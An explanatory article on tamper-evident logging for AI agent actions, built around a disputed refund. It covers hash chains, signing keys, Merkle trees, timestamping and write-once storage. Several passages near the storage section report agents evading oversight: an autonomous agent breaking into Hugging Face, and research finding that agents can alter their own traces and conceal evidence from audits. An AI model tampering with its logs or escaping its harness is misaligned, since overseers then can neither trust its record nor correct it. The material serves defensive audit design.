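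Collisions are much easier to find by trial and error than second preimages. For a 256-bit hash such as SHA-256, a second preimage would take about 2^256 attempts and a collision about 2^128, both far more than anyone can make. In 2017 researchers published two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function, so SHA-1 is unsuitable for a log whose keeper might be a party to the dispute.

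### A chain of four refunds

If the shop hashed each entry separately, the manager could delete an entry together with its hash, and everything left would still check out. In a hash chain, each hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(entry_i, h_{i−1})

Here H is the hash function, h_i is the hash stored with entry i, and the first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash.

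Real hashes are too long to follow on paper, so this example uses a toy function. It adds the refund amount to seven times the previous hash and keeps the last two digits. The shop makes refunds of $45, $1,800, $60 and $32, and the starting value is 0. The first hash is 45. The second is 15, the last two digits of 1800 + 7 × 45 = 2115. The third is 65, from 60 + 7 × 15 = 165, and the fourth is 87, from 32 + 7 × 65 = 487.

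To check an entry, the auditor recalculates its hash from its amount and the previous entry's stored hash, then compares the result with the entry's own stored hash. The manager now changes entry 2 to $180 and tries to hide the change.

| What the manager has changed | Stored hashes | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45, 15, 65, 87 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
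| The amount in entry 2 | 45, 15, 65, 87 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| The amount and hash 2 | 45, 95, 65, 87 | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| The amount and hashes 2 and 3 | 45, 95, 25, 87 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| The amount and hashes 2, 3 and 4 | 45, 95, 25, 07 | pass | pass | pass | pass |

After the first edit, entry 2 fails because 180 + 7 × 45 = 495, which gives a hash of 95, but the stored hash is 15. If the manager replaces the 15 with 95, entry 2 passes but entry 3 fails, because the shop calculated hash 3 from the old value. Each repair moves the failure along by one entry. Deleting entry 2 also causes a failure, because entry 3 would then follow a hash of 45 and give 75 instead of 65.

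The toy function is not secure. An amount of $1,900 gives the same hash as $1,800, so the manager could make that change and every check would still pass. To do the same with SHA-256, the manager would have to find a second preimage.

Every check passes in the last row of the table because the chain contains no secret, so anyone can recalculate the hashes. An ordinary computer can do this in seconds, even for a million short entries.

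The newest entry is even easier to alter or delete undetected, because no later hash depends on it. The manager can change the $32 refund to $320 by recalculating one hash, or delete the entry and leave a valid chain of three. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested a bare chain and found that the changes the chain missed were edits and deletions of the final event. Every entry is the newest for a while, and an operator who has just discovered an expensive mistake has the most reason to change the entry then.

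The rewritten log's last hash is 07 instead of the original 87, and the manager can't fix that difference. If the bookkeeper wrote down 87 at the end of the day, that number is enough to show that somebody has changed something in the four entries. So the shop only needs to put the latest hash out of the manager's reach, rather than a copy of the whole log.

The chain adds very little time compared with a call to a payment company. In the same tests, on simulated agent events, recording an event took a median of 6 microseconds without the chain and 48 with it.

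### What signatures add

The harness can sign each hash with a secret key when writing it to the log. The manager could still recalculate the chain but couldn't sign the new hashes without that key.

Signing the chain protects the log only from people who can't use the key. The harness has to sign entries all day, so the key is usually stored on the shop's own server, and whoever administers that server can also sign an altered chain.

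A signature is still useful when the operator holds the key, because the operator can't easily disown what it has already signed and handed over. Suppose the shop gives a customer's lawyer a signed hash of 87 for its four refunds on Monday, and the auditor a signed hash of 07 for the same four on Friday. The two signatures show that someone with the shop's key signed two versions of one log. The shop couldn't claim that the lawyer had made up the 87, though it could say that a thief had used its key.

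Some logs instead use a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that the software computes from the entry and a secret key. MACs are much faster than signatures, but the same key both makes and checks them, so anyone who can check the log can also forge it. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) note that such logs can't be verified publicly, which rules them out for public financial audits, and that signature-based designs need a lot of computing power. Signing slowed the prototype in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009), which handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core and 10,500 when another machine did the signing. This difference doesn't matter for a shop that issues a few hundred refunds a day.

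Operators who keep logs for years also need to consider whether their signature method will stay secure. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had found the cryptographic weaknesses behind a warning from the US National Security Agency, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026). The US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. A log should name its hash and signature methods so that the operator can switch to new ones and later auditors know which to apply.

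### Keys that the machine erases

If the server keeps one signing key, an intruder who steals it can forge entries from any date, including dates before the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey (1999) address this in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* by changing the key after every entry and destroying the old one.

An earlier version of the paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the procedure. The logging machine starts with a secret key, A_0, and a trusted machine somewhere else keeps a copy. For each entry j, the logging machine then does the following:

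1. It derives an encryption key from A_j and encrypts the entry.
2. It adds the encrypted entry to a hash chain.
3. It uses A_j to compute a MAC over the new chain hash, and stores the MAC with the entry.
4. It computes the next key, A_{j+1} = H(A_j), and erases A_j.

Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so an intruder who arrives after entry 100 finds A_101 but can't work out A_100 or any earlier key. The trusted machine has A_0 and can compute every key needed to check the log by hashing repeatedly.

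Suppose an intruder takes over the shop's server at four o'clock. The 3:02 refund is already in the log and its key no longer exists. The intruder can overwrite the entry and recalculate the hash chain, but can't produce matching MACs. The intruder also can't read the original entry, because its encryption key is gone too. Entries from four o'clock onwards have no such protection, because the intruder holds the current key and can write anything. Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect what a machine logs after an attacker controls it. An intruder who gets in after the machine has written an entry but before it has erased the key can alter that entry too.

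Intruders can also delete entries. If they remove the last twenty and continue logging, the keys for the new entries don't follow from those for the remaining entries, so the check fails. They might instead cut the log short and add nothing, leaving only entries with valid MACs. To expose this, the machine writes a closing entry at the end of every log and then erases the last key. The trusted machine treats a log without a closing entry as suspect.

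All this assumes that the machine was trustworthy at the start, which the parties may dispute. If the shop runs both machines, it has A_0 and can rebuild every key and rewrite the log from the first entry. Even if the bank keeps A_0, the shop could have altered its software to save each key instead of erasing it. Evolving keys protect well against an outsider, and would also help if an agent took control of its own harness partway through a task, but they are much weaker against an operator who planned to cheat from the beginning.

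Schneier and Kelsey also note that a machine with a fast, reliable and permanent connection to a trusted one wouldn't need this scheme, since it could send each entry there as soon as it wrote it. Many more machines have such a connection now than in the 1990s, so evolving keys are most useful on devices that spend time offline, such as vehicles, and when a connection fails.

### A Merkle tree over eight refunds

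Proving a single entry with a hash chain can take a lot of data. Suppose the customer's lawyer has the last hash from a source they trust and wants to check one old refund. The shop has to supply data for every later entry, because each hash depends on the one before. Crosby and Wallach estimate that for a random event in a log of 80 million, this takes 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. With a tree of hashes, their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes.

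A Merkle tree hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, is left. This is the tree for a day with eight refunds, where a1 is the hash of entry 1, b1 is the hash of a1 and a2 together, and so on:

```
                    root
             /                \
           c1                  c2
         /    \              /    \
       b1      b2          b3      b4
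      /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
     a1  a2  a3  a4      a5  a6  a7  a8
```

To prove that the log contains entry 3, the shop gives the lawyer the entry, its position and three hashes: a4, b1 and c2. The lawyer hashes entry 3 to get a3, combines a3 with a4 to get b2, combines b1 with b2 to get c1, and combines c1 with c2. If the result equals the trusted root, entry 3 was in the log when the shop computed that root. Any change to the entry would change a3 and every hash above it.

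Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. With SHA-256, that is 640 bytes.

The lawyer doesn't see the other seven refunds, which makes the tree useful when entries contain private data. But the hash a4 could still reveal what entry 4 contains. If the entry holds only an amount and a date, the lawyer can hash likely amounts until one matches. Adding a long random value to each entry before hashing makes such guesses useless.

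A programmer building a tree also has to make sure that two different logs can't have the same root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs of the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. It requires a zero byte in front of each entry before it is hashed, and a one byte in front of each pair of hashes. Without these markers, an entry made by joining a3 and a4 would have the hash b2, so somebody could replace the log of eight refunds with a log of four odd-looking entries that has the same root.

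Logs whose length isn't a power of two raise a similar problem. *Agent Flight Recorder* pads them by repeating the last entry's hash, so a log of seven refunds has the same root as a log of eight in which the last refund appears twice. This would matter in a dispute over a double payment, although the recorder also gives each event a sequence number, so a reader would notice the repeat. The method of Laurie and colleagues avoids the ambiguity by leaving the tree lopsided.

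The tree can also show that an answer to a search is complete. Crosby and Wallach store a summary at each point in the tree, such as the largest payment below it, and include the summaries in the hashes. Say the eight refunds are $45, $1,800, $60, $32, $25, $90, $15 and $70, and the auditor asks for all refunds above $1,000. The shop returns entry 2 and the hashes and maximums for a1, b2 and c2. These maximums are $45, $60 and $90, so those parts of the tree contain no refund above $1,000, and the auditor knows that entry 2 is the only one in the log.

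### Showing that a newer log extends an older one

The root changes whenever the log grows. An auditor who kept yesterday's root and receives a different one today can't tell from the two roots whether the shop added new entries or rewrote old ones. Crosby and Wallach, and later Laurie and colleagues, solve this with a short proof that every entry in the older log is still in the same place in the newer one.

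Suppose the auditor took the root at four o'clock, when the shop had made six refunds, and takes it again at five, when it has made eight. The root of the six-entry tree was the hash of c1 and b3. The shop now supplies c1, b3 and b4. The auditor hashes c1 with b3 and checks that the result is the four o'clock root. Then the auditor hashes b3 with b4 to get c2, hashes c1 with c2, and checks that the result is the five o'clock root.

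If the manager had changed entry 2 at half past four, c1 would have changed. The original c1 would then give the wrong root for five o'clock, and the altered c1 would give the wrong root for four o'clock, so the manager would need to find a hash collision to pass both checks. The auditor doesn't need to see any of the refunds, and for a log of a million entries the proof contains at most 21 hashes.

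The proof compares only the two roots that the auditor holds. The seventh refund wasn't in the four o'clock log, so the manager could have edited it any number of times before the second root. Laurie and colleagues also warn that a dishonest log keeper could show different people inconsistent versions of the log, each with valid proofs. Their design doesn't prevent this, so someone has to compare the roots that different people received. Crosby and Wallach conclude more generally that a keeper who knows nobody will check a particular root is free to tamper with the entries that only that root covers.

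### Entries lost without an attacker

All of these methods work only on entries that reach the hashing step, and on a busy machine many entries never reach it. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* while building Nitro, a logger for Linux. Nitro records system calls, the requests by which programs ask the operating system to open a file or send data. Such a log fills up very fast, but it could be useful for an agent that runs commands on a server, because it records activity below the level of the harness.

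Nitro signs each record with a MAC inside the operating system's kernel, before an intruder has time to alter it, and changes the key after every record, much as Schneier and Kelsey proposed. It also keeps a running tag that covers all the records so far and periodically saves an encrypted copy. It encrypts the copies because an older system, KennyLoggings, stored its tags unencrypted, so an intruder could delete the latest records, restore the tag from just before them, and leave a shorter log that passed every check. If a log is damaged, an auditor can find the last saved tag that still matches and rely on the records before it.

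The researchers ran seven stress tests 30 times each, including a simulated mail server and a compilation of the Linux kernel. They compared Nitro with QuickLog2, the best earlier logger of this kind, and with eAudit, a fast logger with no protection against tampering. They also built a version of eAudit that included Nitro's cryptography.

| Logger | Tamper-evident | Share of records lost, lowest to highest test |
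|---|---|---|
| eAudit | no | 0% to 4.94% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography | yes | 9.75% to 52.11% |
| QuickLog2 | yes | 30.92% to 98.03% |
| Nitro | yes | 0% to 2.17% |

In six of the seven eAudit tests, QuickLog2 lost at least 90% of its records, even though nobody was attacking the machines. It relies on Linux's standard audit software, which discards records when it can't keep up. Adding cryptography to a logger can therefore make its record far less complete if the extra work slows it down. Nitro avoided most of this problem by having each processor core sign its own records and by moving them to storage less often. It was also 10 to 25 times faster than earlier systems in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times faster with ordinary programs such as a web browser.

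Zhao and colleagues deliberately overloaded the machines in their tests and did not measure losses under lighter use. An operator with thousands of agents running code might see similar losses, but a shop that logs a few hundred refunds a day shouldn't expect them.

Records lost by accident can mislead an auditor. If the software drops a record before hashing it, the next record links to the one before the gap, and every check passes. If it drops the record after hashing it, the check fails just as it would if somebody had deleted the record on purpose. An operator can reduce the confusion by numbering each event as it happens, before it joins any queue, and by logging how many events the software has dropped. A missing number then shows a gap, and a matching count of dropped events makes an innocent explanation more likely.

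A variant called Nitro-R discards repeated records before signing them. This removed about 88% of records in the stress tests and half in ordinary use. By default, it treats identical calls from the same process within one second as duplicates. This looks like a bad idea for a payment log, because two identical requests within a second may be the evidence that the software paid twice. Zhao and colleagues recommend the full version for financial systems.

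The design that makes Nitro fast also makes events harder to reconstruct. Each of the test machine's 36 processor cores had its own key and running tag. The cryptography fixes the order of records within a core but not between cores, so if one core recorded a change to the refund limit and another recorded the refund, an investigator has to rely on the clock to tell which came first.

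## Proving when an entry existed

The log entry for the $1,800 refund is timestamped 3:02, two minutes after the shop raised the agent's limit. That timestamp came from the shop's own server, so a manager who can rewrite the amount can also rewrite the time. A hash chain doesn't prove the time either, because it shows only the order of the entries.

### Four times for one refund

Even an honest log can mislead a reader about time, because one refund has at least four times.

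| Time | What happens | For refund R-4471 | Whose clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The payment company moves the money | 3:02:04 | Payment company |
| Noticed | The harness receives the company's reply | 3:02:07 | Shop |
| Written | The harness writes the log entry | 3:02:08 | Shop |
| Stamped | An outside company dates the entry's hash | 5:00:00 | Outside company |

The event, the notice and the entry are usually seconds apart, but if the reply gets lost, the harness may not detect Monday's payment until it checks on Tuesday morning. There is nothing wrong with an entry written on Tuesday about a payment on Monday, but in a log with a single time field it could look like a refund made on Tuesday or a backdated entry. The harness should therefore record the payment company's time separately from its own. The manager can also rewrite the entry during the two hours before the five o'clock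 stamp, and the stamp will then cover the new version.

### When two clocks disagree

A computer keeps time with a quartz crystal that runs slightly fast or slow. An error of ten parts per million adds up to almost a second a day. Most machines correct this with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The machine requests the time from a server, measures how long the reply took, and adjusts its clock as if the request and the reply had taken equally long to arrive. If the round trip took 40 milliseconds, the error from assuming equal travel times is at most 20 milliseconds.

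NTP works well when set up properly. *Keyless Signatures' Infrastructure* (Buldas, Kroonmaa and Laanoja, 2013) describes a time-stamping network whose clocks stayed within 4 milliseconds using NTP over the internet, but also reports that time on virtual servers could be "choppy". A server's clock can be wrong by minutes if synchronisation is off.

Much smaller errors can make a log misleading. Suppose the shop now requires a manager to approve refunds above $1,000, and the approval server's clock is two seconds slow.

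| What happens | True time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The harness asks for approval | 2:10:05.0 | 2:10:05.0 |
| The manager clicks "approve" | 2:10:06.2 | 2:10:04.2 |

Sorted by time, the log shows the approval 0.8 seconds before the request it answers. An investigator might think somebody had forged the approval, or that it belonged to another refund. The same error can hide a real breach. If a bug had sent the payment at 2:10:05.5, before the manager clicked, the log would show the payment going out 1.3 seconds after the approval.

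Logging each clock's measured error lets an auditor correct the times, but including a hash of the request in the approval is better. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, point out that a hash must come later than its document. If the request contains a random number, nobody can work out the request's hash in advance, so an approval that includes the hash came after the request, whatever the clocks show.

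### Getting a time-stamp from an outside authority

The usual way to get a date from outside is a protocol known as RFC 3161, which Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out. It works like this:

1. The shop's software hashes the entry. It sends the hash to a time-stamping authority, together with the name of the hash function and a nonce, a large random number that it uses only once.
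2. The authority checks that it recognises the hash function and that the hash has the right length. It never sees the entry.
3. The authority returns a token containing the hash, the time, a serial number and the nonce. It signs the token with a key that it uses only for time-stamping.
4. The software checks the signature, the hash and the nonce, and checks that the authority's certificate is still valid. A matching nonce shows that the token is a fresh reply and not a copy of an old one. The software then stores the token with the entry.
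5. Months later, an auditor hashes the entry again, compares the result with the hash in the token, and checks the signature with the authority's public key.

If the token reads 5:00:00 with a stated accuracy of one second, the entry existed no later than 5:00:01, provided the authority was honest, its clock was right and nobody had stolen its key. The token doesn't show how old the entry was, which could have been a minute or a year. It also doesn't name the requester, so it is no evidence that the shop wrote the entry.

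The shop could also get tokens for both a $180 version and a $1,800 version, then produce whichever suited it later. Todd, a Bitcoin developer, points out that someone who expects a dispute can do the same with chat logs by timestamping two conflicting versions. To catch this, someone has to see every hash the shop sends.

The stated accuracy also limits when a reader can tell which of two tokens came first. Adams and colleagues allow this only if the tokens' times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies. If the shop had stamped the request and the approval separately, with each token accurate to one second, a gap of 0.8 seconds would not prove which came first, because the times would have to be more than two seconds apart. An authority can avoid this limit by marking its tokens as ordered, which is a promise that their times always follow the order in which it issued them.

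### A "not before" bound

A token gives the latest time at which somebody could have written the entry. To also show the earliest time, the entry has to contain something that nobody could have known sooner. Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* mentions the closing prices of several stocks. A randomness beacon, which is a service that regularly publishes a fresh random number, is more convenient. The US standards agency NIST gives the example of a beacon that publishes once a minute. In NIST's draft specification, each value has 512 random bits, and the beacon dates, signs and hash-chains the values.

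If the beacon published the value at time r, and the authority stamped the entry at time s with accuracy a, then

r ≤ time of writing ≤ s + a.

Suppose the shop now stamps each entry straight away. The harness puts the 3:02 value into the refund entry and gets a token for 3:03:00, accurate to one second. The harness must have finished the entry between 3:02:00 and 3:03:01.

At 4:10 the manager adds an approval for an earlier refund and dates it 2:55. The harness automatically inserts the newest beacon value, from 4:10, and gets a timestamp token for 4:11. The entry must have been written between 4:10 and 4:11, so the 2:55 date is false.

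A more careful manager would copy the 2:55 value from the beacon's public archive. The token would still read 4:11, because the authority won't issue backdated tokens, so the interval would run from 2:55 to 4:11. The false time would fall just inside that interval, so the stamp wouldn't disprove it. But an interval that long would look odd next to hundreds of entries with intervals of about a minute. An operator should probably set a maximum interval in advance, so that an auditor can treat any entry that exceeds it as undated without arguing about motives.

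The lower bound also applies only to the finished entry, because the manager could have written the text on Sunday and added Monday's value to it.

### Linking each stamp to its neighbours

A dishonest authority can sign any time it likes. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, tried to prevent this by linking each certificate to the one before. The nth certificate is

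C_n = (n, t_n, ID_n, y_n, L_n), with L_n = (t_{n−1}, ID_{n−1}, y_{n−1}, H(L_{n−1})).

Here t_n is the time, ID_n identifies the customer, y_n is the hash the customer sent, and L_n holds the same details for the previous request, plus a hash of that request's link. The service signs C_n. After the next request arrives, the service also tells the customer who made that request.

Anyone who doubts the shop's stamp can ask the next customer for their certificate, which should contain the shop's hash, and can keep checking certificates along the chain in either direction. To backdate an entry to 2:55, the service would have to get the entry's hash into certificates that other customers already hold. Haber and Stornetta concluded that the only possible fraud was a fake chain too long for even the most suspicious challenger to check to the end.

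A timestamping service can backdate an entry with the help of only one customer. Suppose a shop has a meaningless document stamped at 2:55, right after a bakery's. At 4:10 the shop writes a false approval, and the service issues a second certificate dated 2:55, also linked to the bakery's. The bakery knows that the shop came next, which fits both certificates. The service then links new requests to the false certificate, so a challenger who follows the chain forward also finds genuine customers. The jump from 2:55 to 4:10 might raise suspicion, but the protocol sets no limit on such gaps. Someone could expose the fraud by trying to trace a path from the false certificate to a genuine one issued at 3:30, because no such path exists.

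The remedy is to publish the links where the service can't change them. Bayer and colleagues suggest combining many customers' hashes in a Merkle tree and printing the root in a newspaper, which libraries then keep on microfilm. Haber and Stornetta meant their scheme to work without a trusted service, but Just argues that it does so only if the links are published.

Haber and Stornetta also proposed a method with no central service. Software uses the entry's hash to choose, say, ten other users at random, and all ten sign the hash and the time. If a tenth of users are corrupt, a forger would need to try about ten billion entries before drawing ten corrupt users. The drawback is that all ten users have to respond on demand.

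### Hash calendars and Bitcoin

Buldas and colleagues work with a hash calendar, which the company Guardtime runs as a commercial service. Every second, Guardtime's servers combine the requests they have received into one Merkle tree. The root of that tree becomes the new rightmost leaf of a much larger tree, the calendar.

A stamp's time comes from its leaf's position in the calendar. In a calendar covering eight seconds, only the fifth leaf is reached from the root by going right, left, left. Changing a stamp's time would change its path, and its hashes would no longer lead to the correct root hash. Guardtime periodically publishes this root hash. *Blockchain-based publishing layer for the Keyless Signing Infrastructure* (Jämthagen and Hell, 2017) gives once a month as an example. After publication, anyone can check a stamp without the company's servers. Until then, a customer depends on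 the company and on other users who would notice a changed calendar.

OpenTimestamps, which Todd announced in 2016, uses Bitcoin in place of a newspaper. Bitcoin is a public ledger that many computers maintain by adding blocks of transactions. Once a second, an OpenTimestamps server combines the hashes it has received into a Merkle tree and passes the root to a calendar server (not the same as a hash calendar). The calendar server is meant to include the root in a Bitcoin transaction. One transaction can cover any number of hashes, so the service is free. Each block's header contains a time and the root of a Merkle tree of the block's transactions, so a series of hashes connects the shop's entry to a dated block.

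The shop gets an incomplete proof in about a second and can download the rest a few hours later. If it never downloads the rest and the calendar server closes, the proof may be useless, so the software uses two calendar servers by default. Todd estimates that a block's time is accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day. That is accurate enough to show that an older entry wasn't written last week, but not to distinguish an entry written at 2:58 from one written at 3:02.

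| Method | Whom one must trust | Precision | Delay | If a thief steals the signing key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed token (RFC 3161) | The authority | As stated in the token | One request and reply | Every token signed with that key is in doubt |
| Linked stamps with publication | Whoever keeps the published copies | Between neighbouring requests | Until the next publication | Published links still hold |
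| Hash calendar | The service until publication, then the published copies | One second | A token soon after each one-second round; an independent check after publication | Published stamps still hold |
| OpenTimestamps | The Bitcoin network | Two or three hours | About a second for an incomplete proof, hours for a full one | The finished proof doesn't rely on one |

A signed token seems the sensible starting point for most payment disputes, because it is quick and precise, and EU law presumes that some such tokens are accurate. An operator could add a free OpenTimestamps proof in case the authority is dishonest or a key is stolen.

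### Stolen keys and ageing algorithms

A thief with an authority's key can sign tokens for any date, so the authority's genuine tokens can no longer be trusted either. As a precaution, Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a list of every token it issues, or that the customer get tokens from two authorities. An authority that closes down with its key still secure should revoke its certificate and state the reason, so that its old tokens stay valid. If it gives no reason, all its tokens count as invalid.

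Cryptographic algorithms also become less secure over time. Haber and Stornetta note that this is worse for time-stamps than for payments, because a broken hash function casts doubt on every earlier stamp that relied on it, whereas past bank transfers remain valid even if someone later breaks the method that authenticated them. Stamping the old stamp again with a newer method, before the old one fails, avoids this problem.

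"How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document" (1991) proposed renewing a timestamp by stamping only the old certificate. This is a mistake, because once somebody can find two documents with the same hash, the old certificate fits both. Bayer and colleagues corrected it a year later by requiring the new stamp to cover both the document and its certificate.

*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) standardizes this for archives that may have to keep signed data for 30 years or more. If only the authority's key or signature method is at risk, the archive can timestamp the old token without reading the documents. If the hash function that covers the documents is weakening, the archive has to read every document and hash it again, which an operator who has kept only the hashes can't do.

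### What no stamp can date

Suppose the shop's refund entry contains the 3:02 beacon value and has a token for 3:03. The agent could still have made the refund at 2:58, over the old limit, and the harness could have written the entry four minutes late. The beacon value and token only show when the entry was written, so the payment company's own record is better evidence of when the money moved.

Haber and Stornetta describe narrowing this gap by making stamping part of the event. A telephone switch could require linking data from the previous call before connecting a new one. Similarly, a payment company could reject any refund request that lacked a fresh beacon value, and stamp each accepted request before paying. That would establish both an earliest and a latest time for the request, but it needs the payment company's cooperation.

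Otherwise, the best an operator can do is stamp every entry promptly, including routine ones. Haber and Stornetta reason that people rarely know which documents will prove incriminating until it is too late to change them. Todd adds that if auditors know when a break-in happened, they can set aside entries stamped before it.

Prompt stamping does nothing for an entry that was wrong from the start, such as the shop's original $180 one.

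## Storing the log where its subject cannot change it

A dated hash can show that the manager altered the refund entry, but it can't restore the original. Suppose the manager deletes the whole day's log and blames a failed disk. The auditor still has the five o'clock hash, which proves that some file existed by then. Without a copy of the file, nobody can tell whether it listed an $1,800 refund.

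The shop needs both hashing and storage that blocks deleting or overwriting files. Hashing reveals a change after it has happened. The storage prevents the change, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs it.

In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face and took about 17,600 actions over five days. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) quotes the developer Brian Kuan, who says that by Hugging Face's own account only some of the agent's logs were retrievable. *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could alter traces kept within their reach. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses an economic model to predict that more frequent audits won't deter every such agent unless the evidence survives concealment.

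### Deletion, retention and what goes in

Anyone choosing a store should ask who can delete entries, who can shorten their retention period, and who decides what goes in. The retention period is easy to forget, but a manager who can't delete a file locked for two years may be able to shorten the lock to one day and delete the file the next day.

The table compares the options. Write-once storage prevents a file from being changed or deleted until a set date. Only some services let privileged users override this.

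| Store | Who can delete early | Who can shorten retention | Attacker it stops | Attacker it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disk on the shop's server | Any administrator | Any administrator | Staff with no access to the server | The manager, an intruder, or an agent that can reach the file |
| Write-once, overridable mode | Users with a special permission | The same users | Most staff, and an intruder using an ordinary account | Anyone who has or steals that permission |
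| Write-once, strict mode | On Amazon's service, only someone who deletes the whole account | Nobody | A manager with full administrator rights | An owner willing to lose the account |
| Another organisation's account | That organisation | That organisation | Someone with every password the shop has | An insider at the other organisation |
| Customer's copy | The customer | The customer | A shop that rewrites what it has already sent | A shop that never sends the entry |
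| Attested hardware | Depends on where it saves the log | Depends on where it saves the log | A shop that secretly replaces the recording program | Anyone who can delete the saved log |

With every option, the shop's own software determines what goes in the log, though attested hardware lets an outsider check which program is running. If a programmer makes the harness log $180, the storage will protect that entry whether or not the amount is correct.

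### Write-once storage

AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* documents the write-once service in Amazon's cloud storage. In compliance mode, its strict form, not even the root user, who has full control of the account, can delete a locked file or shorten its lock. Users with the right permission can only extend the lock. The one way AWS gives to delete the file early is to delete the whole account. A manager could hardly do that unnoticed, but the owner of a failing business might be willing to do it openly.

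The other form, governance mode, lets users with a special permission override the lock. Their request must include an explicit instruction to do so, but AWS's web console includes that instruction by default, so a manager with the permission can delete a locked log there as easily as any other file.

Even in compliance mode, the lock covers only one version of a file, not the file's name. If the manager asks the service to delete Monday's log without specifying a version, the service reports success and adds a delete marker. The log appears to be gone, but the locked version still exists. The manager can also upload a false log under the same name, which then becomes the current version. So an auditor should ask for every version and start with the oldest.

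A default lock may also not apply to every file. The shop might set a two-year lock for everything in a bucket, AWS's term for a storage container, but a file that arrives with its own retention setting keeps that setting. A badly written harness could therefore upload Monday's log with a one-day lock. The shop can prevent this by adding a rule that sets a minimum period.

The lock period is hard to choose in advance because nobody knows when a dispute will start. AWS offers a legal hold with no end date, but any user with the relevant permission can remove it. Once a dispute has begun, extending a compliance-mode lock is safer because nobody can undo the extension. An event hold keeps a file locked until someone releases the hold, and for a fixed time after that. If the shop closes a complaint on 1 March 2027 and releases a hold with a one-year duration, the log stays locked until 1 March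 2028.

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, differs in two ways that matter for evidence. First, each retention policy starts unlocked so that customers can test it, and users can shorten or delete it until someone locks it. Showing an auditor a two-year policy therefore proves little unless the policy is locked. Second, according to Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*, in the edition for China, Azure refuses to delete a storage account that has a container with a locked policy. Unlike at AWS, an operator therefore can't remove the log by deleting the account.

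### Somebody else's account

*Agent Flight Recorder*, which supplied the eight fields for the refund, treats a hash chain and write-once storage as enough for an internal audit. This setup is less convincing when the shop is a party to the dispute, because the shop controls the storage account.

The shop could instead send its entries to an account that its outside accountants run, and give the harness permission to add files but not delete them. An intruder who stole every password in the shop could not then remove old entries. A second account owned by the shop would also stop an intruder who controlled only the server, but it wouldn't stop a director who can give orders to the administrators of both. The accountants depend on the shop's fees, so a customer may not regard them as neutral.

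If the connection to the remote log store fails, the harness can keep entries on the shop's server until it returns, where the manager could change them, or it can stop making refunds. For small refunds, keeping the entries on the server is probably better. An agent that moves large sums should perhaps stop until the connection returns.

### Copies held by the customer

Kuan's halo-record is an open-source package that runs inside an agent and writes a hash-chained line for each tool call, model call, data access and approval. It is meant for companies that sell agents to other businesses. Zorz explains that the customer can check the file without a key, an account or the seller's permission.

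The copy is good evidence only if the customer receives it before a dispute arises. If the seller hands over the file only after a complaint, the seller could have first deleted a day of embarrassing records and recalculated the hash chain. Kuan proposes a witness outside the seller's control that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. This would reveal whether records it had already counted were later lost, but not whether the software failed to write a record in the first place. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a witness service and so has a financial interest in saying that customers need one, but the argument is sound.

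A customer's copy may also contain too little to replace a lost original. Halo-record keeps hashes of the values and a redacted summary, never the raw arguments. An amount might remain in the summary, but if only its hash remains, the customer can do no more than test guesses at the amount. Halo-record redacts by looking for common patterns of secrets and personal data, which can miss a name in the middle of a sentence.

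For the refund, the simplest way to give the customer a copy would be to email a receipt containing the payment company's confirmation of $1,800. But a customer who was overpaid by $1,620 has little reason to keep the receipt.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's administrator can't read or alter. In a process called remote attestation, the processor hashes the program's code and signs the result. An outsider then checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a published version. If the hashes match, the outsider knows which program did the recording without taking the shop's word for it.

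*Agent Flight Recorder* proposes attestation, as future work, for the gateway through which an agent calls its tools. Currently, a verifier has to trust that the operator sent every call through the recorder. With attestation, the verifier could check that the gateway ran an unmodified program. This would help most if only the gateway held the password for the payment company, since otherwise the shop could make payments from another program. A stolen attestation key or a route around the protected area would still defeat the scheme.

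Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is any good. The shop's original harness, which copied $180 from the agent's closing message, would have passed attestation if the shop had published that version.

### Erasing one customer from a permanent log

Suppose the customer who received the $1,800 asks the shop to delete their personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to erasure, though the shop may have a legal duty to keep some payment records. If the log is in compliance mode, the shop can't delete the entry before the release date. If the shop can delete the entry, doing so will make the hash chain fail at the next one.

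*Saxony-Anhalt regulator says recycle bin does not count as GDPR deletion* (Rijo, 2026) covers a regulator's guide for small German firms. By the same reasoning, a delete marker that hides a file but leaves the locked version in place probably doesn't count as deletion either.

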